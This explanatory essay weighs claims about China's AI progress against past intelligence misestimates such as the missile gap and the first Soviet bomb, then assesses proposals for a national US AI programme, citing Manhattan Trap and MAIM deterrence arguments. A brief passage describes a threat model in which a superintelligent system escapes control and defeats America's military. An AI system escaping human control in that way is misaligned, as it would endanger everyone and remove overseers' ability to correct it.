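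In August a panel of outside experts noticed something that did not fit. They had expected the Soviets to have carried out 30 to 40 test flights by then, but there had been only 25. They concluded that the Soviets were working at a "deliberate" pace and had no crash programme. The agencies accepted this but still forecast far too many missiles. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reproduce the forecasts that the agencies approved in February 1960, together with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have:

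| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was between 35 and 50 times too high.

Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, had a good reason to doubt such numbers. Using the experience of American missile contractors, he calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. But in the spring of 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. American spy planes had not covered much of the Soviet Union, so they could easily have missed a few launch sites, but they were much less likely to have missed every sign of such a large building programme. The CIA's review found that the estimators had nevertheless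 decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment. That is logically correct, but the lack of evidence should still have lowered their numbers.

Satellites settled the question. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records that the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in September 1961. They now believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of the first, cumbersome ICBMs and wait for a better model. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50.

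The same estimate put the number of launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of Europe. This was almost exactly what the agencies had believed before the new evidence. The Soviet missile threat was therefore real, but much of it was aimed at America's allies.

The United States had meanwhile started or sped up about a dozen nuclear attack programmes in parallel. Bird and Bird think it was probably ahead in ICBMs from as early as 1959. The missile gap also became an issue in the 1960 presidential election, which John F. Kennedy won after attacking the Eisenhower administration as weak on defence. The alarm did some good, because it added to the pressure for the reconnaissance programmes that eventually disproved the gap.

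### The first Soviet atomic bomb

In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that the Soviet Union would most probably complete its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The earliest date it considered even "remotely possible" was mid-1950, according to the excerpt in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. In 1946 the analysts had given a range of 1950 to 1953. Steury observed that their further work made the forecast more precise but less accurate.

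The forecast depended mainly on uranium. The best ore, which the United States and Britain controlled, was at least 50 percent uranium, while Soviet ore often contained as little as 1 or 2 percent. Western countries also restricted exports of equipment that might help process it. American analysts assumed these restrictions were working and used the Manhattan Project as a guide to how long the remaining steps would take.

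They also had evidence that pointed the other way. An informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium this pure can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and so much of it had no other plausible use. Analysts calculated that the shipments could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But they trusted old geological surveys more, and concluded that the Soviets did not have enough ore for a project of that size. The Soviets had in fact been mining uranium in the Urals since at least 1946.

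The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, almost four years before mid-1953, the date the CIA had thought most likely. Five days later an American weather plane picked up radioactive debris from the explosion. Burr (2009) notes that CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 forecast on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that his agency had been wrong by only "a few months", which is roughly true of its earliest date but not of its main forecast.

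Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project help explain how quickly the Soviets built an atomic bomb. Burr writes that espionage saved them a year or two, whereas the CIA's analysts believed it had not helped at all.

Confidence in the forecast may be one reason the CIA neglected the subject. The office responsible produced about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none specifically about the Soviet bomb. The surprise of the Soviet bomb was then one of the reasons for NSC 68, a government paper of April 1950 that called for a massive increase in military spending. The first Soviet test of a thermonuclear weapon, a far more powerful kind of bomb, came as another shock in August 1953, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The two surprises probably made American officials more willing to believe the worst about Soviet missiles a few years later.

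### DeepSeek in January 2025

After DeepSeek released R1, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment". Many commentators said that China had caught up for only about $6 million. American companies were then spending tens of millions of dollars to train a model, according to 80,000 Hours.

The $6 million came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1. The company multiplied the hours its Nvidia H800 chips had worked by an assumed rental price:

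2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The sum covered the final training of V3. DeepSeek stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1, and it did not reflect what the company had paid for its chips. The figure was useful for comparing training runs, but people often repeated it as the cost of building a rival to OpenAI from scratch.

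DeepSeek's efficiency was a real achievement, but almost two years later Chinese models were still about six months behind. The people who said China had caught up had judged the gap just after a strong Chinese release, as others did with Kimi K3 in July 2026.

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. Investors worried that developers who needed fewer chips would buy fewer, but by July the company was worth more than before the fall.

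Critics also used R1 to argue against export controls, which Jensen Huang and others said had failed. R1 was a poor test of the stricter rules, because Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the original 2022 limits, and the US government did not ban the chip's sale to China until October 2023.

### Why the estimates went wrong

The fear of a German bomb and the belief in a missile gap both came from inferring what a rival was doing from what it could do. In January 1960 the new defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the agencies had begun to look at what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. This was a sensible change, but intentions are harder to observe, and the new forecasts were still much too high.

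Knowing what a rival can do is more useful for ruling things out. The Manhattan Project's intelligence staff correctly thought that Japan had not got far towards an atomic bomb, because it had little uranium, too little industry and too few physicists. But the same kind of reasoning failed for the Soviet Union because the analysts underestimated its uranium supply. Forecasts of Chinese AI that rely on chip shortages could go wrong in the same way if China has more chips than outsiders think, or if distillation helps its developers more than expected.

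Secrecy made all these errors easier, but it did not always make the rival look stronger. Stalin hid the Soviet bomb because he did not want the Americans to speed up their own work. Khrushchev hid how few missiles he had and boasted of many more. An outsider who knew only that Moscow was secretive could not have told whether it was hiding strength or weakness, so secrecy alone is weak evidence of a hidden lead.

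The Air Force also had something to gain, since it expected a larger Soviet threat to bring it more money, and its forecasts were usually the highest. In the 1960 estimate it predicted about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, predicted about 50. Even the lower figure was more than ten times too high, so self-interest can explain much of the disagreement but not the whole error. It explains even less about the German case, in which many of those who raised the alarm were refugees with good reason to fear Hitler.

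Analysts also seem to have risked less by overstating a threat than by understating it. When the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, presented the lower forecasts to the Senate in January 1960, Senator Lyndon Johnson said the members wanted to know why the agencies had changed how they measured the threat. The senators' special counsel, Edwin Weisl, cross-examined Dulles until late in the afternoon. Later that year the Air Force raised its forecasts while the other agencies cut theirs. The government had broken up the CIA office that predicted too late a date for the Soviet bomb. The office had other failings, including not foreseeing the Korean War, but Steury found that critics cited the bomb first.

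The CIA is not a neutral source on the missile gap. It prepared its review for its director to use with the incoming Nixon administration, so it had a reason to spread the blame. Comparing the forecasts with the actual number of launchers is more reliable, because it does not depend on anyone's account of their motives.

### What these cases can tell us about China

Three overestimates out of four cases do not mean there is a 75 percent chance that American officials are overestimating China. Four cases are too few to give such odds, and these are famous because the mistakes were dramatic. Historians have less reason to write about estimates that were roughly right, such as the one for Soviet medium-range missiles.

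The cases are more useful as a guide to which kinds of evidence to trust. The low number of Soviet missile tests, the missing construction workers and the calcium shipments were all physical traces of what the Soviets were or were not doing, and each supported the correct conclusion before the matter was settled. Khrushchev's speeches and American assumptions about Soviet strategy were much less reliable.

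Some claims about a rival's lead will be easier to check in AI, because anyone can test an open-weight model. Testers can check within weeks whether a Chinese developer has caught up, whereas the belief in a missile gap lasted four years. Beijing's intentions may be harder to find out, because a data centre that trains a frontier model can look much like one that serves ordinary customers, unlike a launch site, which has a recognisable shape.

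The 1949 test supports Kuiken's advice to assume that China could surprise the United States at any time. The missile gap shows how expensive that assumption can become if nobody decides in advance what evidence would be enough to drop it. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted an AGI project to have a separate team tracking China's progress. The Manhattan Project had such a team, Alsos, which found in about a year that Germany had no bomb, but the project continued. Such a team can prevent an unnecessary race only if someone with the power to stop the project is willing to act on its findings.

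## How can a claim about China's AI be tested?

Many people who make public claims about China's AI benefit when others believe them. Their claims may still be true, but their stake in being believed is a good reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker.

### Who gains if China seems close

Transformer's article on how the race argument reached Washington draws on a longer paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, who is Transformer's editor. They traced what American companies wanted when they brought up China:

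- Soon after China published its 2017 AI plan, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that put the contest over technology on a level with the space race.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of Facebook users. He warned that if Congress restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government.
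- Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they pushed for a larger Pentagon budget for AI. Scale's Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.
- In January 2025, the day after he attended Trump's inauguration, Wang ran his "AI War" advertisement in the *Washington Post*. It had a QR code that led to a five-point plan for winning.

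These examples show that companies found the argument useful, but not that it won them the contracts, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI.

There is some direct evidence that mentioning China sways policymakers. According to Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen has described policymakers who favour regulation until he mentions China, and then decide that American companies must succeed. He may overestimate how persuasive he is. The same article quotes Hashim, who said experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works", but he also worked on the Transformer research, so he is not an independent witness. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a more independent source, analyses the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 and finds that industry representatives often appealed to rivalry between countries. Several senators then adopted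 their view that protecting American values requires leaving AI development largely unrestricted.

OpenAI used the argument in its advice to the government on the AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying this, but the warning also fairly describes the 2030 goal in China's 2017 plan.

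Transformer discloses its interests. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on catastrophic risks, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The foundation also funded RAND and CSET, two of the organisations that the article says shaped Biden's China policy. The article therefore criticises the influence of Transformer's own funder, which counts in the article's favour.

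### Who gains if China seems far behind, or harmless

Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei and Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, disagreed at a conference about selling chips to China. Amodei said such sales were "mortgaging our future", while Su wanted the world to build on American technology. Both had a commercial interest, because AMD earns more if the US government allows the sales, and Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers who want to buy the chips. The government had an interest too, since it planned to take 15 percent of the revenue.

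Su also said that the most advanced chips should remain under export controls. Those controls reduce AMD's sales, so her support for them is better evidence of what she believes than her case for exports is.

Chip sellers do not always play China down. Jensen Huang, who resigned as head of Nvidia in November 2026 (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*), argued that export controls had failed. That argument is most persuasive if China's engineers seem very capable and its government does not seem very dangerous.

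People who want to slow AI development, by contrast, need their audience to believe that China is far enough behind for a slowdown to be safe. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that fear of China has become a regular excuse for not regulating. Her evidence needs as much checking as Wang's. Amodei has an interest in both directions, because his case for export controls depends on China being a threat, while his case for pacing depends on the United States having enough of a lead to give some of it up.

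China's government also has an interest. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that people in China had used its models in apparent influence operations aimed at American debates about AI. OpenAI wants to build data centres, so it gains if opposition to them looks foreign, but it can also see how people use its models, which outsiders cannot.

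A reader can ask whether the speaker would have made the same claim if it were false. If a lobbyist would warn about China whether or not the warning was true, the warning by itself is not evidence. The facts he cites may still be good evidence, and anyone can check them without trusting him.

### Qian's six perceptions

Qian's December 2026 essay examined the "but China" bundle, her name for six beliefs that people use to argue that the United States cannot risk regulating AI. Three are about inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data). The other three are about what happens to models after they are built (commercialisation, the use of open-weight models, and *diffusion*, meaning the spread of AI through an economy or around the world).

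People who argue that China is strong in AI talent usually point to well-known figures who came back from the United States, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. Qian uses a wider sample of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, and finds that 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of American salaries and have less compute for experiments. This is good evidence against a mass return, but the sample leaves out younger researchers who never went to America. Qian also notes that DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, but DeepSeek is just one laboratory and is unusually lean.

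China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian objects that China has less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of its electricity. The per-person figure matters little, because a government can send power to data centres without dividing it equally among people. Her better argument is that China lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn extra power into computing. Cheap electricity does help China run less efficient chips, and would matter much more if Chinese factories ended the chip shortage.

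The usual claim about data is that state surveillance and a closed internet give Chinese developers data that nobody else has. But models learn language mostly from the open web, where only about 1.1 percent of the content is in Chinese. Platforms such as WeChat do not share their text, and Chinese companies have little reason to trade data. Raw text also matters less than it used to. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, would fall from 67 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7 percent by late 2026. Later stages need expert examples and practice tasks, and China's industry for producing them is young. Her argument does not fully address the concerns of the Commission, which also worried about data from factories and machines. That data could help China build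 better robots even if it adds little to a language model.

Commercialisation has some enormous numbers behind it. Fortune (2026) reports an official figure of 140 trillion tokens a day for China, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024. With 1.4 billion people, that comes to:

140 trillion ÷ 1.4 billion = 100,000 tokens per person per day

That is roughly the length of a novel for every person in China, every day, so software must be producing or reading most of it. The number shows that use is growing quickly, but it doesn't measure how much of that use is useful or what anyone paid for it. Fortune also quotes a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies who called China "the big winner in this tech war" because of share valuations, adoption and electricity, none of which concerns how good the models are.

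The evidence on open-weight models is stronger. Trivium China says that roughly 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, start from Chinese ones. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives examples from countries friendly to the United States. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its launch and partly government-funded, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's Sea-Lion uses Alibaba's Qwen. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, sees this as a sign that America's bet on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper ones. But the 70 percent leaves out the strongest American competition, because outsiders cannot build derivatives from the weights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models. And a Japanese company that adapts DeepSeek's model does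 not improve DeepSeek's next one, though it may give China some influence in Japan.

Diffusion may matter most to people who care about economic power. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) argues that Washington is overlooking this competition, because African developers choose models based on price and access. But price is not a permanent Chinese advantage. Irene Zhang pointed out in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that Kimi K3 costs more than earlier Chinese open models, a burden for poorer countries. China's AI Plus policy sets high targets for domestic adoption, but a target for 2030 does not show how many factories use AI well today.

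Qian traces the exaggerated claims to three errors:

1. People mistake ambition for achievement, for example when they treat an official adoption target as if China had already met it.
2. They mistake resources for capability, as when they infer better models from a larger electricity supply.
3. They mistake single examples for the whole. Two famous returnees do not make a general movement of researchers back to China.

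The same errors can make China look weaker than it is. An American data centre that a company has only announced is also an ambition, and America's larger stock of chips is also a resource. Qian judged the inputs mainly by whether they would let China overtake the United States during a temporary slowdown, but an input that makes little difference over several months could matter a great deal over ten years.

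### Six questions to ask

A short test can catch most of these mistakes:

1. What exactly is the claim about: an intention, a capability, a resource or adoption? Evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.
2. What is the primary source? A newspaper may be repeating a think tank that is summarising a translation.
3. What date does the evidence come from? A comparison of models can be out of date within weeks.
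4. What is the measure, and what does it leave out?
5. What would we expect to see if the claim were false? If the answer is "exactly the same thing", the evidence is worthless.
6. Who has checked it, and did they have access to the original data or the model itself?

Wang's claim that China was spending three times as much on AI concerns a resource, so even if it is true, it does not show that Chinese AI is better. Which spending is counted matters even more, because American spending on AI is mostly private. China could be ahead in government spending but far behind in total spending.

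The table applies the questions to two claims that lean in opposite directions.

| Question | "China is racing towards AGI" | "China is hopelessly behind" |
|---|---|---|
| What is the claim about? | An intention | A capability, plus a forecast that China cannot catch up |
| Primary source | Official plans and company founders' statements; Helberg cited none | Results from tests of the models |
| Date | November 2024 | Depends on the latest release; the best estimates are from autumn 2026 |
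| Measure | How much of China's best compute and state money goes to AGI | Months until a Chinese model matches an American one |
| What we would see if it were false | Laboratories publish and compete, and state money goes mainly to other things | Chinese models keep reaching American levels after a fairly steady delay |
| Who has checked | Lovely read the Commission's report; Chan examined Chinese policy | CAISI and UK AISI tested models themselves |

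### "China is racing towards AGI"

Whether China is racing to build AGI depends on what "China" and "racing" mean. Some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but Helberg's claim is about the whole country, and the evidence looks much more like what we would expect if that claim were false.

The opposite claim also needs testing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as "a fiction" and that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. This describes the evidence better than Helberg's claim does, but a reader who remembered only the word "fiction" would overlook DeepSeek and Alibaba.

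The date matters because intentions can change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. It adds that China might feel compelled to race if this account of the threat becomes widely accepted. Helberg's claim could therefore become true partly because Americans acted on it.

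### "China is hopelessly behind"

Senior American officials have made a milder version of this claim. In clips played on the Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* in June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The statements are compatible, because Bessent was describing the present gap and Burgum was describing the stakes. Bessent's claim is reasonable if a gap of half a year counts as substantial.

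"Hopelessly" adds a forecast, and the record so far does not support it, because the delay has not grown from year to year.

The reaction to Kimi K3 shows how quickly opinions can change. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk said that American models had seemed to be pulling further ahead until K3 shattered "that illusion". According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), K3 was the first Chinese model to lead the website-building ranking. Someone who saw only that ranking would think China had caught up, but K3's hacking results alone might lead them to dismiss it entirely.

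Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns against the second mistake, criticising "AI stack myopia", a fixation on the advantages that explain America's lead today. Those advantages could shrink as the technology changes or as China finds uses for its own strengths, so a large lead in chips now is only moderate evidence that America will lead in the 2030s.

A forecast is much easier to test when it has a date. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports two forecasts of when China would have a model as capable as Claude Mythos. A co-founder of Zhipu told Elon Musk that it would happen before the end of 2026, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, put it at February 2027. The co-founder has a company to promote, but his forecast can still be checked at the end of 2026.

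Testing the claim first requires a definition of "as capable". One fair method would be to have the same testers give both models the same hacking tasks under the same conditions, as CAISI and UK AISI did with K3. If a Chinese model matched Mythos by February, it would be hard to keep calling China hopelessly behind in hacking. If none had by the summer, that would support the idea of a growing gap, but it wouldn't show that China could never close it.

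### What only intelligence agencies can learn

Outsiders can learn a lot from public material. Epoch AI studied 1,604 job postings from Chinese AI companies to learn which chips they use. Its best guess was that laboratories often use Chinese chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. Zhipu did train an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips, but the model is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest. Epoch could not tell from the postings how much compute each company has or how the company divides it between projects.

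Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit insiders and break into computer systems. They may therefore be able to answer questions that public sources can't:

- Have China's leaders privately ordered an AGI programme?
- How capable are the models that laboratories have not released?
- How much compute does each laboratory have, and what does it use it for?
- Are the army or the security services secretly directing a laboratory's research?

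The Chinese government already has some test results for Chinese models. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that developers must run a series of tests and submit the results to regulators before releasing a model. Most of these tests concern political content, so a spy who obtained the results might learn more about censorship than about a model's ability to hack or do AI research.

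Secret evidence can be wrong, as the missile gap showed. When an official cites it, readers can still ask whether it concerns intentions or capabilities, how old it is and whether any agency disagreed. The official could answer all three questions without exposing a source.

### What Congress may ask the government to report

Two proposals from 2026 would put much more of this evidence in writing. One is the *China AI Power Report Act*, which Republican Jon Husted introduced in the U.S. Senate with Democrat Mark Warner. It would require the secretaries of commerce and state to report on Chinese AI within 180 days of the bill becoming law and then every year for three years. They would have to consult the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the White House science office.

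Each report would contain 16 assessments. The most useful ones for testing claims about an AI race cover:

- the performance, production and cost of Chinese AI chips, and the share of usable chips that factories get from each batch
- the training compute and test scores of China's most important models, and how well they can hack or speed up AI research compared with the best American models
- the compute of the five most capable Chinese organisations, and where it came from
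- public funding and foreign investment
- how many controlled American chips reached China, and how much compute Chinese companies used remotely
- whether American export controls are working

Most of this concerns resources, capability and adoption. The bill addresses intentions by requiring an assessment of the goals for AI development that the Communist Party has stated "explicitly and implicitly". This requirement is closest to Helberg's claim, but the word "implicitly" gives officials wide latitude to infer the goals they already expect.

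The bill would require the secretaries to present Chinese figures next to comparable American and allied ones where they can, so Congress would be less likely to get a number like 140 trillion tokens with nothing to compare it to. The main report would have to be unclassified, though it could have a secret annex. As far as the protection of secret sources allows, the public part would have to cover how many AI chips China's leading producers made in the past year, how many they would probably make in the next, and how far Chinese AI had spread abroad.

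One weakness is that the Commerce Department runs the export controls and would help to judge whether they work. An outside body such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would have less reason to judge the controls favourably.

James Moylan, the Republican delegate from Guam, filed a nearly identical list on 17 June 2026 as an amendment to the House defence bill, which Harrigan also wanted to amend. Moylan's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the commerce secretary report alone, and to two committees. The Senate version names seven committees, including both intelligence committees, whose members would be better placed to compare the report with secret evidence.

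Both remain proposals. The Senate bill's text records its introduction and referral to a committee but no vote, and it is unclear whether the House adopted Moylan's amendment. If the outgoing Congress does not pass the Senate bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

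## Would a national programme make the United States safer?

A national programme would probably make American models harder to steal, and it could give developers more time to make them safe. It could also provoke China and give whoever ran it enormous power at home. Several of the benefits don't require merging the laboratories. The worst dangers come from using the programme to race for superintelligence.

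### The case for centralising

Theft is the clearest reason to centralise. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it at once, so one successful theft could cut China's lag on that model from months to days. A single project should be easier to guard than several. Suppose five laboratories each have a 10 percent chance of losing their best model to spies in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is:

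1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41 percent

A single project with the same security would have a 10 percent chance of theft, and a government that vetted the staff and guarded the buildings might reduce that. These numbers are invented. A merged project would also hold everyone's secrets in one place, so a theft would do more damage.

Centralising AI development would also move decisions about a potentially decisive technology from company bosses to elected leaders. Gibbons notes that people such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei decide individually whether to release models that could eventually harm millions. Congress and the courts can check a president, and voters can remove one. Advocates make a similar argument about the world as a whole. If AI is going to give some government military superiority, most Americans would rather it were a democratic one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024)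 quotes Amodei's call for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

A government could also bring electricity, land and chips together faster than companies that compete for the same electrical transformers. It may not need to merge the companies to do this. A June 2026 column in the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad suggests a "grand bargain" in which the state supplies energy, skilled people and other inputs, and companies cooperate more closely on reviewing new models.

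Merging the American projects could allow more time for safety work, which would be harder to achieve in other ways. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its closest American competitor, and the United States is six months ahead of China. If the company spends three months on extra safety work, it falls behind its American competitor. A merged project could spend the same three months and still be three months ahead of China. It would therefore be safer while keeping the United States in the lead, provided that its leaders used the time this way. A president who wanted the largest possible lead might use the pooled chips to go faster instead.

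Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president who helped set up the Pentagon's AI office, said in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that a Manhattan-style effort "makes perfect sense" for someone focused on keeping the lead, but that it might spur China to race. He said a moratorium would reduce the danger of a rogue AI but could let China get ahead.

### The Manhattan Trap

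Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman wrote the fullest argument against racing. They did not try to work out how likely superintelligence is or whether anyone could control it. Instead, they took two assumptions from the case for a race and asked what else would follow from them:

1. The first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage over all the others. For this to happen, its military power must jump so suddenly that nobody can keep up, and it must be able to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents.
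2. States act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean.

Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions make a race dangerous in three ways. The first is war. If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Being able to attack with hackers or conventional weapons could make an attack more likely, because Beijing might not expect full-scale American retaliation.

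The second danger is that a system able to defeat China's armed forces could escape control and defeat America's too. Control would be hardest during the sudden jump in ability that would create the military advantage. A third danger is that whoever controlled the system would have an advantage over American voters, courts and legislators as well as over foreign armies. A hurried and secret project would give the public little chance to object.

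A supporter can deny the first assumption. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, describes AI as improving continuously, with no threshold that brings a decisive advantage. That would give China less reason to attack, but it would also weaken the case for the United States to hurry. The supporter could still want a programme for other reasons, such as protection from theft. Katzke and Futerman's argument does not rule that out, because they distinguish a race for superintelligence from keeping a general technological lead.

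The second assumption is also open to doubt. Katzke and Futerman accept that a race need not risk war if China does not understand the importance of superintelligence, if the project stays secret, or if China thinks it can win. The first condition may partly hold today, since the published evidence does not show that China is racing, but a publicly announced American crash programme could quickly change that. The project is probably too large to keep secret. And if the programme greatly widened the American lead, China would no longer think it could win.

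The best reply to Katzke and Futerman is that American restraint might not prevent any of this. If China builds superintelligence anyway, the world could still lose control of it, and the United States would also face a dominant China. They answer that the two countries are in a *trust dilemma*, where each would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. The table illustrates this with invented scores for how good each outcome is for the United States.

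| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 4 | 1 |
| The United States races | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that China holds back, American restraint has an expected value of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and racing has an expected value of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is above 50 percent, so evidence that China is holding back can change which choice is better.

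Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the United States expects to win, control the system and avoid an attack. Racing is then better for the United States whatever China does. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust is not enough to make restraint worthwhile in this case; that takes penalties or other changes to the incentives. Much of the disagreement between Katzke and Futerman and supporters of a race is therefore about what the winner would gain.

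Katzke and Futerman think inspections could provide the necessary trust, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This seems too optimistic, since training sites can be hard to tell apart from ordinary data centres. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, which uses a game-theoretic model, adds that a government cannot prove it is keeping an agreement if it does not know what its own companies are doing. It also argues that the threat of punishment deters less as AGI comes closer, because less time remains to punish a country that cheats.

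The first difficulty is a reason for more government involvement. RAND's researchers recommend licences, audits, incident reports and registers of computing power. These measures would give Washington evidence to show Beijing, and none of them requires the government to own a laboratory.

### Would China sabotage the project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called a single government-led project a destabilising bid for dominance. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. The other two had recently been connected with more competitive proposals. Schmidt's think tank had recommended several AGI "moonshots" that January, and Wang had placed the "AI War" advertisement.

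They compared the situation with nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Their version, *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), works as follows:

1. A state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rivals see danger whether it succeeds or fails. If it loses control of the system, every country is at risk. If it keeps control, it can threaten their survival.
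3. The rivals therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and do so if necessary.
4. Because each state expects this, none makes an all-out attempt.

The sabotage threatened under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could range from spying and blackmail to cyberattacks and strikes on power plants and data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy a Pragmatic Path to Doom*, a critical forum post, objects that this sounds like a violent "hot war". The objection is fair, because MAIM could be far less peaceful than the word "deterrence" suggests.

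A simple calculation shows what the threat depends on. Suppose Beijing believes that an American project has a 30 percent chance of giving the United States dominance, an outcome it scores as a loss of 100. Its expected loss is 30. If sabotage has an even chance of stopping the project, an attack would save 15:

0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15

If Beijing expects to lose 10 from American retaliation, sabotaging the project is still worthwhile. But if sabotage has only a 10 percent chance of success, it would prevent an expected loss of 3, which is less than the 10 lost to retaliation, so Beijing should leave the project alone.

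The chance may well be low. One reader of Hendrycks's post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* commented that cyberattacks cannot reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that there are dozens of major data-centre campuses. Physical attacks could do more lasting damage, such as the kind Harris and Harris worried would take six months to repair. But bombing a data centre on American soil would be far more likely to start a war than hacking it.

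The attacker would also have to know when to act. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that there is no clear threshold for acting and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unreliable. During the "missile gap" scare, for example, Washington badly misread Soviet missile production. If China misread American data centres as badly, it might attack a project that posed no threat.

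Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that MAIM requires security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for other states to see what a project is doing and disrupt it. A national programme would upset this balance if it succeeded in keeping out China's spies, which is one of its main aims. Beijing would know less about the project's progress and might feel it had to act early.

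A supporter could reply that the right response to threats of sabotage is to make sabotage harder. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend something similar in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want a more resilient AI industry, so that an attack would achieve little and rivals would have less reason to attempt one. In the calculation above, this is like cutting an attack's chance of success from 50 percent to 10 percent. MAIM, by contrast, needs rival projects to remain vulnerable, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would deliberately keep them vulnerable under what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

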